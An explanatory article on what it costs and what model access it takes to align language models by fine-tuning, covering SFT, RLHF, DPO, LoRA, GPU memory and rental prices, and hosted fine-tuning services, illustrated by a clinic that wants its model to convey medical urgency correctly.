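# Cost and Access Limits on Alignment by Fine-Tuning

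## Who wants to align a model, and what access they have

Aligning a language model means making it behave as its makers or users intend, which includes following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Fine-tuning requires computing power, mostly from graphics processors (GPUs), and access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many people who would like to change a model's behaviour lack one or both. The companies that build the strongest models keep the weights on their own machines and sell only the models' outputs. An outsider's options depend on whether they lack computing power, access to the weights or both, and on how much of the model the seller exposes.

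### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word but sometimes a fragment or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some now have trillions.

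In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web, through the network and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing text, but that doesn't make it useful. Given a patient's question, it may well continue with more questions, as a forum page would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers close this gap with later training, called post-training.

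Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers of this kind. SFT changes the weights much as pretraining does, by training the model to predict each next token, but the text it learns to imitate is now the kind of answer people want.

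Next came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and from these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to give any answer a score. The usual assumption ties scores to preferences by a simple formula:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. The language model then wrote answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model's weights towards answers with higher scores. The standard recipe includes a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, because training can otherwise push the model into producing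 odd text that makes the reward model's scores unreliable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning can both go. Their method, DPO, takes a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each such triple, training minimises

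−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β sets how tightly the reference holds the model back. In words, the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was, the rejected one less likely, and the push is hardest on pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. The experiments went up to models of six billion weights.

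According to *WildTrace* (2026), developers now typically combine SFT, DPO and a stage of reinforcement learning that often uses GRPO. GRPO scores each answer against a group of other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need one of the extra networks that PPO uses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes its main distinction between learning from expert-written answers and learning from the model's own answers after they have been scored.

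Fine-tuning brought large gains from the start. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They also chose the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT over GPT-3 71% of the time, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Fine-tuning took little computation compared with pretraining, though Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that such comparisons leave out the cost of the human labels.

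### Three parties and a clinic

The laboratory that owns a model can change anything about it, and it trains one model for many customers. That training reflects the wishes of a narrower group than the word "alignment" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

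A business or public body that deploys the model may want something else. For example, a clinic that buys access to a model to answer patients' messages might want to change it so that it states its uncertainty when a case is unclear and sends emergencies to the emergency department. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts both fitting a model to a particular task and keeping its output safe as alignment, and the clinic's wishes fall under both.

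*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports the clinic's request. It tested 12 models on medical cases with four levels of urgency, from watching the problem at home to going to the emergency department now. On the 527 cases with one clear answer, the models' conversational replies conveyed too little urgency in 14% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, and too much in at most 8%. Claude Opus 4.7 chose too low a level in 7% of cases when asked to pick one outright, but its conversational replies conveyed too little urgency in 26%. Much of the error therefore lies in how the model answers, and medical knowledge alone will not fix that. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the urgency of the replies, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but it agreed with human readers at least as often as they agreed with each other. On a further 217 cases, where physicians themselves disagreed,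 the models' answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians' judgments, so they understated the uncertainty.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions during a visit. Penda did not fine-tune the model. It put its own protocols and Kenyan guidelines into the prompt, and set the threshold for a red alert mainly by rewording the prompt and adding examples. Missing vital signs had to trigger an alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered far too many alerts at first, so Penda loosened that rule, because acting on every alert would have changed its way of working too much. A laboratory training one model for everybody is badly placed to make this kind of local judgment. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics,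 clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patients' reports of how they felt did not differ significantly. Several of the study's authors work at OpenAI.

The third party is the outside researcher, such as an academic or independent evaluator, who may want to change a model to learn what is in it and often has no plan to use the changed model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning as a way to search for harmful capabilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. In the clinic's case, a researcher might ask why a model picks the right level of urgency when asked outright but conveys a milder one in conversation. Answering that could require looking at the model's activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing a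 reply.

### Four levels of access

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek R1, though its training data usually stay private. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and outsiders use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. APIs differ in how much access they give to the model.

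| Access | What the outsider can read | What the outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Weights, activations, token probabilities, text | Anything, including the training method |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Text, as a rule | The weights, but only through uploaded examples and a few settings |
| Token probabilities | Text, and the probabilities of possible next tokens or the raw scores (logits) behind them | The prompt and, where the API allows it, the choice of each next token |
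| Text only | Text | The prompt, and which answer reaches the user |

If the clinic had the model's full weights, it could collect pairs of replies to patients with chest pain and mark the reply that sends the patient to hospital as preferred. It could then run DPO on its own machines and inspect the outcome, without any patient record leaving the building.

Under hosted fine-tuning, the clinic uploads its examples and the provider trains the model under its own rules. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBOX-ADAPTER*, complain that the customer can adjust little beyond settings such as the number of passes over the data, and often cannot find out which parts of the model the training changed. They also say that health records are too sensitive to upload without strict safeguards, which is the problem the clinic faces.

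Token probabilities let the clinic see more without changing the model. Suppose the model gives "appointment" a probability of 45% and "emergency" 40% at the decisive point in a reply. If the reply says "appointment", only the probabilities show that "emergency" was almost as likely. Providers have a motive to withhold them, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Hosted fine-tuning can change the weights without showing the customer anything new, so these levels of access don't quite build on one another.

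With text-only access, the clinic can rewrite the instructions it gives the model, add examples, and choose among the model's answers or correct them before a patient sees them. Penda's tool needed only text access.

Research papers call full access white-box, partial access grey-box and text-only access black-box. The terms come from software testing, and authors agree on the two extremes but not on where fine-tuning belongs. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning requires white-box access or the form of grey-box access closest to it, which they call "de facto white-box" and which lets outsiders run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access if users supply only their own data, and as white-box access if they choose the training objective. Sun and colleagues classify models by whether users can access the weights and token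 probabilities, so a closed model with a fine-tuning service can still count as a black box. A claim that a method works on "black-box models" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what information from the model the method uses.

### Cost and access are separate constraints

Cost and limited access often occur together, but they are separate obstacles. *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing* (2022) distinguished them: users could not train models such as GPT-3, which their makers released only as APIs, while models with public weights could still be too large for many researchers to fine-tune.

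The obstacle to aligning an open-weight model is cost, which more funding or more efficient methods can ease. The best-known way to cut the cost is LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. LoRA alone doesn't help with a closed model. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) explains that even a small adapter has to learn from signals that pass back through the whole model, so whoever runs the training needs access to the model's internal computation. Pan and colleagues likewise note that adapters make fine-tuning cheaper but don't solve the problem of closed models.

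Some proprietary models can be fine-tuned through a hosted service, so both papers overstate the limit when they treat fine-tuning such models as impossible or infeasible. But the provider sets the terms of that training. A clinic that wants to choose its own training objective or examine the weights afterwards cannot buy that access to a closed model at a price it can afford, however many GPUs it has. The clinic might instead train a smaller open-weight model freely, but it risks starting from a weaker model.

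A deployer also rarely starts from a base model. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) says that an organisation normally pretrains a model and fine-tunes it before opening it to the public. Charnock and colleagues list a "helpful-only" version, which has not had training against harmful answers, among the special kinds of access that an evaluator might receive. This implies that the version on sale has had that training. Most closed models therefore come already aligned to their makers' intentions, so the clinic is adjusting an aligned model.

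This makes the clinic's task easier in one way, because the model already follows instructions and the clinic can tell it what to do. It also limits how much of the research the clinic can apply. An experiment in which a few examples in the prompt make a base model behave like an assistant does not show that the same examples would change a finished assistant's behavior any further. The maker's post-training may also be what made the conversational replies mild, though Linzmayer and colleagues did not trace the cause. If it is, the clinic would have to counteract that training with whatever access it has.

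## What an alignment training run costs

Anyone who has a model's weights can align it by fine-tuning, so the remaining obstacle is cost. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 example answers costs less than $200 in rented GPU time for a model with 70 billion weights, a common size among open-weight models. The larger costs come from holding the model in memory, generating answers to be scored during reinforcement learning, collecting people's judgments, and repeating the work until it succeeds.

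### Memory

A model has to fit into GPU memory before anyone can train it, and Nvidia's H100, a standard GPU for this work, has 80 GB. Running a finished model usually takes two bytes per weight. Training takes eight times as much, as Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out. They analysed mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, with Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating weights. For every weight, the GPUs must store:

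- the weight itself (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error (2 bytes)
- a 32-bit copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits (4 bytes)
- two running averages that Adam keeps, one of recent gradients and one of their squares (8 bytes)

The total is 16 bytes per weight, a count that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, therefore takes 3 GB to store but at least 24 GB to train. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes 1.12 TB, which fills 14 H100s, and training one with a trillion weights takes 16 TB, which fills 200.

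These are minimum figures, because training also has to keep the activations in memory to compute the gradients. In one of Rajbhandari and colleagues' examples, GPT-2's activations took about 60 GB, far more than everything else combined. Storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest reduced this to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

Dividing 1.12 TB by 80 GB gives 14 GPUs, but that many are enough only if the numbers can also be split among them. In the simplest setup, each GPU holds all the numbers and works on different examples, so adding GPUs speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each one needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method splits the numbers, so that each of 64 GPUs holds a 64th of them. The GPUs then exchange about 50% more data than in the simplest setup, which makes fast connections between them important. Cloud providers often rent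 H100s in machines of eight, so in practice a user who needs 14 GPUs has to rent 16.

Preference training can need more memory still, because other models have to be present during training:

| Method | Models in memory | Bytes per weight | Memory for 70 billion weights | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The model in training | 16 | 1.12 TB | 14 |
| DPO | The model in training and a frozen reference copy | 18 | 1.26 TB | 16 |
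| PPO | The model in training, a value model also in training, a frozen reference copy and a frozen reward model | 36 | 2.52 TB | 32 |

A frozen model needs only its weights in memory, so it adds two bytes per parameter. PPO trains a value model alongside the language model to predict, partway through an answer, what score the finished answer will get. Training the value model takes another 16 bytes per parameter.

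Teams can avoid most of this extra memory use. DPO compares the model with its reference only on a fixed set of answers, so a team can compute the reference's probabilities once, save them, and remove the copy from memory. The PPO figure is for four models of equal size, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT with reward and value models of only 6 billion weights. GRPO has no value model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from a version of GRPO that also drops the penalty for drifting from the reference, so it needs no reference copy. They didn't need a reward model either, because they trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. This brings the memory for training back to 16 bytes per weight, but they needed a separate group of GPUs to generate the answers.

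### The computation in one run

The usual estimate of the computation in a training run is

computation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Each token takes about two operations per weight on the way forward through the network, and about four on the way back, when the software works out the gradients.

Suppose the clinic from the previous section has 50,000 example replies of about 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on them once takes 6 × 70 billion × 50 million, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a single H100 would need 52,500 seconds, or about 15 GPU-hours. The 16 GPUs that the clinic has to rent to get enough memory would finish in under an hour.

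That speed is realistic for a well-tuned system. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail the training of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-weight model processed 1,960 tokens per second per GPU in pretraining, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second by the same formula. A small fine-tuning job may well run less efficiently, but even at half the speed it would take only 30 GPU-hours.

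Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, puts on-demand H100 rental at about $2 to $12 per GPU-hour and cites a market median near $3.39. He writes for Akash, which rents out GPUs itself. The clinic's run costs about $50 at the median and about $180 at the top of the range. It costs $87 at the $5.97 per GPU-hour that Amazon charges for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

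Waiting for GPU rental prices to fall has not saved money lately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. It also reports that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, so a clinic that wants 16 connected GPUs for one afternoon may have more trouble finding them than paying for them.

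DPO costs more than SFT because each prompt comes with two answers, and both also have to pass through the reference model. With the same number of prompts and answers of equal length, DPO takes about 2.7 times as much computation. The ratio is similar in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which estimates 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO on one H100. Both runs used LoRA adapters and made three passes over the data. At the median rental price, they would cost $37 and $111.

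Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory for the amount of computation they do. Such a model sends each token through only a small part of the network, so computation depends on the active weights, while memory depends on the total. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one from the company Reflection, with 501 billion weights, of which only 23 billion are active for any token. Fine-tuning Beam on the clinic's 50 million tokens would take a third of the computation that the 70-billion-weight model takes, but seven times the memory, or about 100 H100s by the 16-byte rule. The GPU time would still cost little if the clinic could rent 100 connected GPUs for a few minutes, but it usually can't.

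### What a single run leaves out

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers that are then scored, and writing is much slower than training on finished text. The GPU can process all the tokens of an answer at once during training, but it has to generate them one at a time because each token depends on the one before. It also has to read the weights from memory again at every step, which leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. Ettinger and colleagues measured this on a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. Even after they had more than tripled the speed of their system, generation used only about 1% of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity, compared with about 41% in their pretraining on H100s.

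Ettinger and colleagues therefore used about five times as much computing for generating answers as for training with their 32-billion-weight model, and about 14 times as much with the 7-billion-weight one. These were reasoning models whose answers could run to 32,000 tokens. The clinic's replies to patients would be a few hundred tokens and take far less computing to generate. But reinforcement learning requires several answers to every prompt, and new ones as the model changes, so the clinic could not generate them once and reuse them as it does its SFT examples.

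Human judgments can cost more than the GPUs. If a nurse needs three minutes to read a patient's message and choose the better of two replies, 5,000 comparisons take 250 hours. At any clinical wage, that costs far more than the $50 to $200 of computing. Developers increasingly avoid this labour by using models to generate the comparisons. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from one model and the rejected answers from a weaker one. DPO on these pairs improved the model even where further imitation of good answers had stopped helping. This method works when a stronger model reliably writes better answers. It is less useful to a clinic that finds the strong models convey too little urgency, because the preferred answers would have the same fault.

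The cost of fine-tuning also includes discarded runs, because the first attempt seldom has the right learning rate (the size of each update), mix of examples or number of passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the final few runs. Its example is Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, whose developers ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-weight models before they had their final model. If that ratio held for the clinic, whose final run costs $50, developing the recipe would cost $500 to $5,000. A small organisation could still afford that, and it is probably less than it would pay the engineer who does the work. For a laboratory whose final run costs $200,000, the same ratio would give $2 million to $20 million.

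Much of this work has to be repeated for each new base model. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped for them to predict good settings, so they have to search for them each time. They limited the expense by developing the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applying it to the larger model. If the clinic moved to a newer model, it could keep its examples and comparisons, but it would have to train and test again.

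### Bills from published models

Alignment training took little computing at first. For the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the speed assumed above, the two stages would take about 300 and 3,600 H100-hours, or roughly $1,000 and $12,000 at the median price, though generating the answers would in practice run more slowly. Neither dollar figure includes pay for the 40 contractors.

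The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a general assistant, V3, and a reasoning model, R1-Zero, from the same base model, which allows a cleaner comparison of the compute used for alignment and for reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's post-training at about 5,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That is about 0.2% of the full training run, not counting earlier experiments. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, for the reinforcement learning that taught R1-Zero to reason through problems. Teaching the base model to reason took about 20 times as much GPU time as turning it into an assistant.

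Olmo 3 gives the most complete account of costs. Ettinger and colleagues reserved 1,024 H100s and took about 56 days to train and evaluate the 32-billion-weight Think model. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine.

Those nine days included a lot of repetition. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, using about 37,000 GPU-hours to produce one usable set of weights. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. A full search over DPO learning rates needed only about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, but an unstable cluster stretched it over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to similar faults. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs,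 which used about 113,000 more GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price.

One of those SFT runs took about 9,200 GPU-hours, compared with 15 for the clinic's, mostly because it used far more text. At the speed the model reached in pretraining, 9,200 GPU-hours are enough to process about 65 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the clinic's 50 million. Much of the training data for Olmo 3 Think consisted of long worked solutions, because the aim was to teach the model to reason in mathematics and code as well as to follow instructions and chat.

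Scores for Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a sister model that answers without reasoning at length first, help to separate these purposes. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 8.2 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Its safety score fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, then rose slightly to 89.5 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, DPO raised its score from 42.2 to 69.7 and reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8. So most of what the clinic might call alignment was in place before reinforcement learning began.

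Following precise instructions is an exception. On IFBench, which tests how well a model obeys exact constraints in a request, the Think model rose from 34.4 to 47.6 with reinforcement learning and reached 68.1 after the 21 extra days. A program can check whether a reply meets these constraints, so this part of alignment can use the same training methods as mathematics.

The split of compute between training stages varies by project. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours on H200s, the H100's successor, for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the reinforcement learning run that produced the released model. That run stopped after 40 steps. These figures exclude tests, retries and discarded runs, which, according to the textbook, are likely to dominate the total.

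Research on reinforcement learning indicates how large those excluded items can be. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, to find out which design choices make the training scale well. One run on a model with 8 billion weights took 100,000 of those hours. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports over a million A100-hours of experiments on models with 4 to 12 billion weights, with at least four reinforcement learning runs for each combination of data and method. Both projects trained models to solve problems with checkable answers, mainly mathematics, and not to be safer or more polite. Their figures therefore show how much computing reasoning research can take, and a clinic doesn't need to do that research itself.

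Post-training has grown relative to pretraining since InstructGPT, when it took under 2% as much compute. According to Beam's report, Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. It then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300 GPUs for four weeks, generating more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the pretraining total. Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Most of the post-training compute went to those abilities, so the total is far more than alignment alone required. Beam did also have safety training, and it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

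### Training fewer weights

Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per weight because every weight can change. LoRA avoids this by training only an adapter. A layer's weights form a matrix W, and LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, for example 16. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, but training adjusts only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4% as many.

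Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with seven large matrices. A rank-16 LoRA adapter on all of these matrices has about 207 million weights, 0.3% of the model. Only the adapter weights need gradients and Adam's averages, and at 16 bytes each they take up 3.3 GB. The frozen model needs two bytes per weight, or 140 GB. The total of about 143 GB fits on two H100s with some room for activations, whereas full fine-tuning needs 14. LoRA also makes DPO's separate reference copy unnecessary, because switching off the adapter restores the reference model.

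The saving in computation is smaller, about a third of the total. LoRA skips only the gradient calculations for the frozen weights, because the error signal still has to travel back through the whole model.

Most of the 143 GB is now the frozen model. *QLoRA* (Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed how to shrink it by storing each frozen weight in four bits instead of 16 and expanding the weights again whenever the computation needs them. The adapter stays at higher precision. Seventy billion weights then take 35 GB, and the adapter brings the total to just under 40 GB before activations. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB GPU. A clinic would then have to buy one graphics card instead of two connected servers.

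The adapter can learn as well as full fine-tuning if there isn't too much to learn. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an American AI company, compared the two over a range of ranks and dataset sizes. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store. It also handled large batches of examples per update less well. Adapters on the attention layers alone, an early practice, did worse than adapters on all layers, even with a higher rank.

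In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to how little information the training signal contains, since a long answer yields only one score, whereas in SFT every token of the example carries information. Their reinforcement learning tests used mathematics problems, so the finding may not transfer fully to a reward model's judgments of tone or urgency. Thinking Machines also sells LoRA training, which gives it a commercial interest in the result. Still, a clinic's dataset of 50,000 replies is well within the range where the study found no loss in performance.

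### Paying by the token

A clinic can also avoid renting GPUs by using a training service such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, customers send instructions from their own computers, the company trains a LoRA adapter on its cluster, and customers can download the result. Amazon's SageMaker AI also trains open-weight models for customers. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* lists small models such as Llama 3.2 1B and very large ones such as Kimi K2 Thinking, including several base models, which have had no assistant training.

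The customer controls each step of the training separately, including computing the gradients, updating the adapter and sampling new answers. The clinic could therefore write its own training objective, which hosted fine-tuning of closed models rarely allows. It would still have to send its patients' messages off-site.

The cloud company Beam (2026), which shares its name with Reflection's model, published Tinker's prices as of 17 July 2026. Training on a million tokens cost $0.44 with Qwen3-8B, $0.74 with gpt-oss-120b and $4.84 with Kimi-K2.6. The clinic's 50 million tokens would cost $22, $37 and $242. Qwen3.6-27B cost $4.10 per million, over five times as much as gpt-oss-120b, though it has less than a quarter of the weights. It uses all its weights for every token, while gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts and uses only some of them. Prices like these mainly reflect computation, since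 Tinker can keep a model in memory for many customers at once. The clinic would therefore pay little for the memory that would otherwise require it to rent dozens of GPUs.

Reinforcement learning is also affordable at these prices. With Kimi-K2.6, sampled tokens cost $5.49 per million, somewhat more than training tokens. If the clinic had the model write 16 replies of 500 tokens to each of 5,000 patient messages, it would pay about $220 to generate the replies and $194 to train on them, plus the cost of scoring. These prices include an increase that took effect on 17 July. Training prices rose by about 10% for most models and 42% for gpt-oss-120b, while sampling prices rose by 50% for most models and 91% for gpt-oss-120b.

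### What an open-weight model gives up

At these prices, cost is no longer a strong reason for a clinic to avoid fine-tuning. The stronger reason is that a clinic can train this freely only on open-weight models, and the best models are closed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

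Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so the lag for any one model is less certain than the average lag.

The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower a model's score. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at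 six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. None of these figures measures how well a model judges a patient's symptoms, so the clinic would have to test that itself.

The four-month figure also applies only to the most capable open-weight models, which have become very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the investor Tunguz lists among the releases of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Full fine-tuning would take 45 TB of memory, or 560 H100s. Even at four bits per weight, the model takes up 18 H100s. After training, the clinic would need that much hardware for as long as it used the model to answer patients, or would have to pay a company that has it.

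A smaller open model needs less hardware but is further behind the best closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100 at four bits per weight. It scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.0.

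## What the makers of closed models let customers train

Some makers of closed models sell hosted fine-tuning, in which they train a model on a customer's examples and then charge the customer to use it. The clinic could start from a stronger model than any it could download, but it has few to choose from. OpenAI is closing its service, Amazon has retired the one Claude model its customers could tune, and Google's newest tuning method covers only its lighter models.

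### A hosted job, step by step

The customer starts by writing a file of examples, one per line, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file needs at least 10 examples, and 50 good ones are enough for a first attempt. If they make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more. The clinic's file would contain patients' messages and replies that convey the right urgency. After uploading it, the clinic would choose a base model and a training method. It could also set the number of passes over the data, the number of examples in each update and a multiplier for the learning rate.

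According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, an automated safety check then screens the examples. It begins when the customer starts the job and takes longer for large files. The clinic's file might fail the check because some patients will have written about suicide or illegal drugs, but the guide doesn't explain what makes a file fail.

The customer has nothing to do while the model trains. In OpenAI's worked example, a tiny job on the small model GPT-4.1 nano finished about 15 minutes after submission, though larger jobs can take hours. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass over the data and keeps the last three, so the customer can go back to an earlier copy if the model has started to memorise its examples. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) lists a training price of $25 per million tokens. At that price, one pass over the clinic's 50 million tokens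 would have cost $1,250, about five times what Tinker charges for the open-weight Kimi-K2.6.

Before the customer can use the model, OpenAI tests it for 13 categories of harm, such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. If the model fails too often in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. A model that advises a patient with chest pain to wait until tomorrow could still pass. The nearest category is advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and it isn't clear that merely mistaken medical advice would count. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

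A model that passes gets a name beginning with "ft:". The customer puts this name in its requests in place of an ordinary model's name, and never receives the model file. OpenAI continues to run automated safety tests on tuned models and to monitor how customers use them.

OpenAI's guides say that training updates the model's weights, but not whether it changes all of them or adds an adapter. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that Google's service trains adapters because they can run on the equipment that already serves the base model. One copy of Gemini in GPU memory can then serve many customers, with each customer's small adapter added for that customer's requests. Google places the finished model at a private address in the customer's own cloud project. If the customer trains in Google's European region, Google also serves the model from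 the EU, which may matter to a European clinic, although patients' messages would still leave the clinic.

### How much the customer can decide

With supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies the answers it wants, and with DPO it marks the better of two answers. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud, recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as helpfulness. The tone of a reply to a worried patient seems to be one such quality.

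Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer the most control. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers, and the provider runs the reinforcement learning with those scores. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation. Its score is

score = 0.5 × (verdict is correct) + 0.5 × (quality of the explanation)

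A simple text comparison sets the first term to 1 or 0, and GPT-4o scores the second between 0 and 1. The clinic could give half the score for choosing the right level of urgency and half for wording that conveys it. This would target the fault that Linzmayer and colleagues found in conversational replies.

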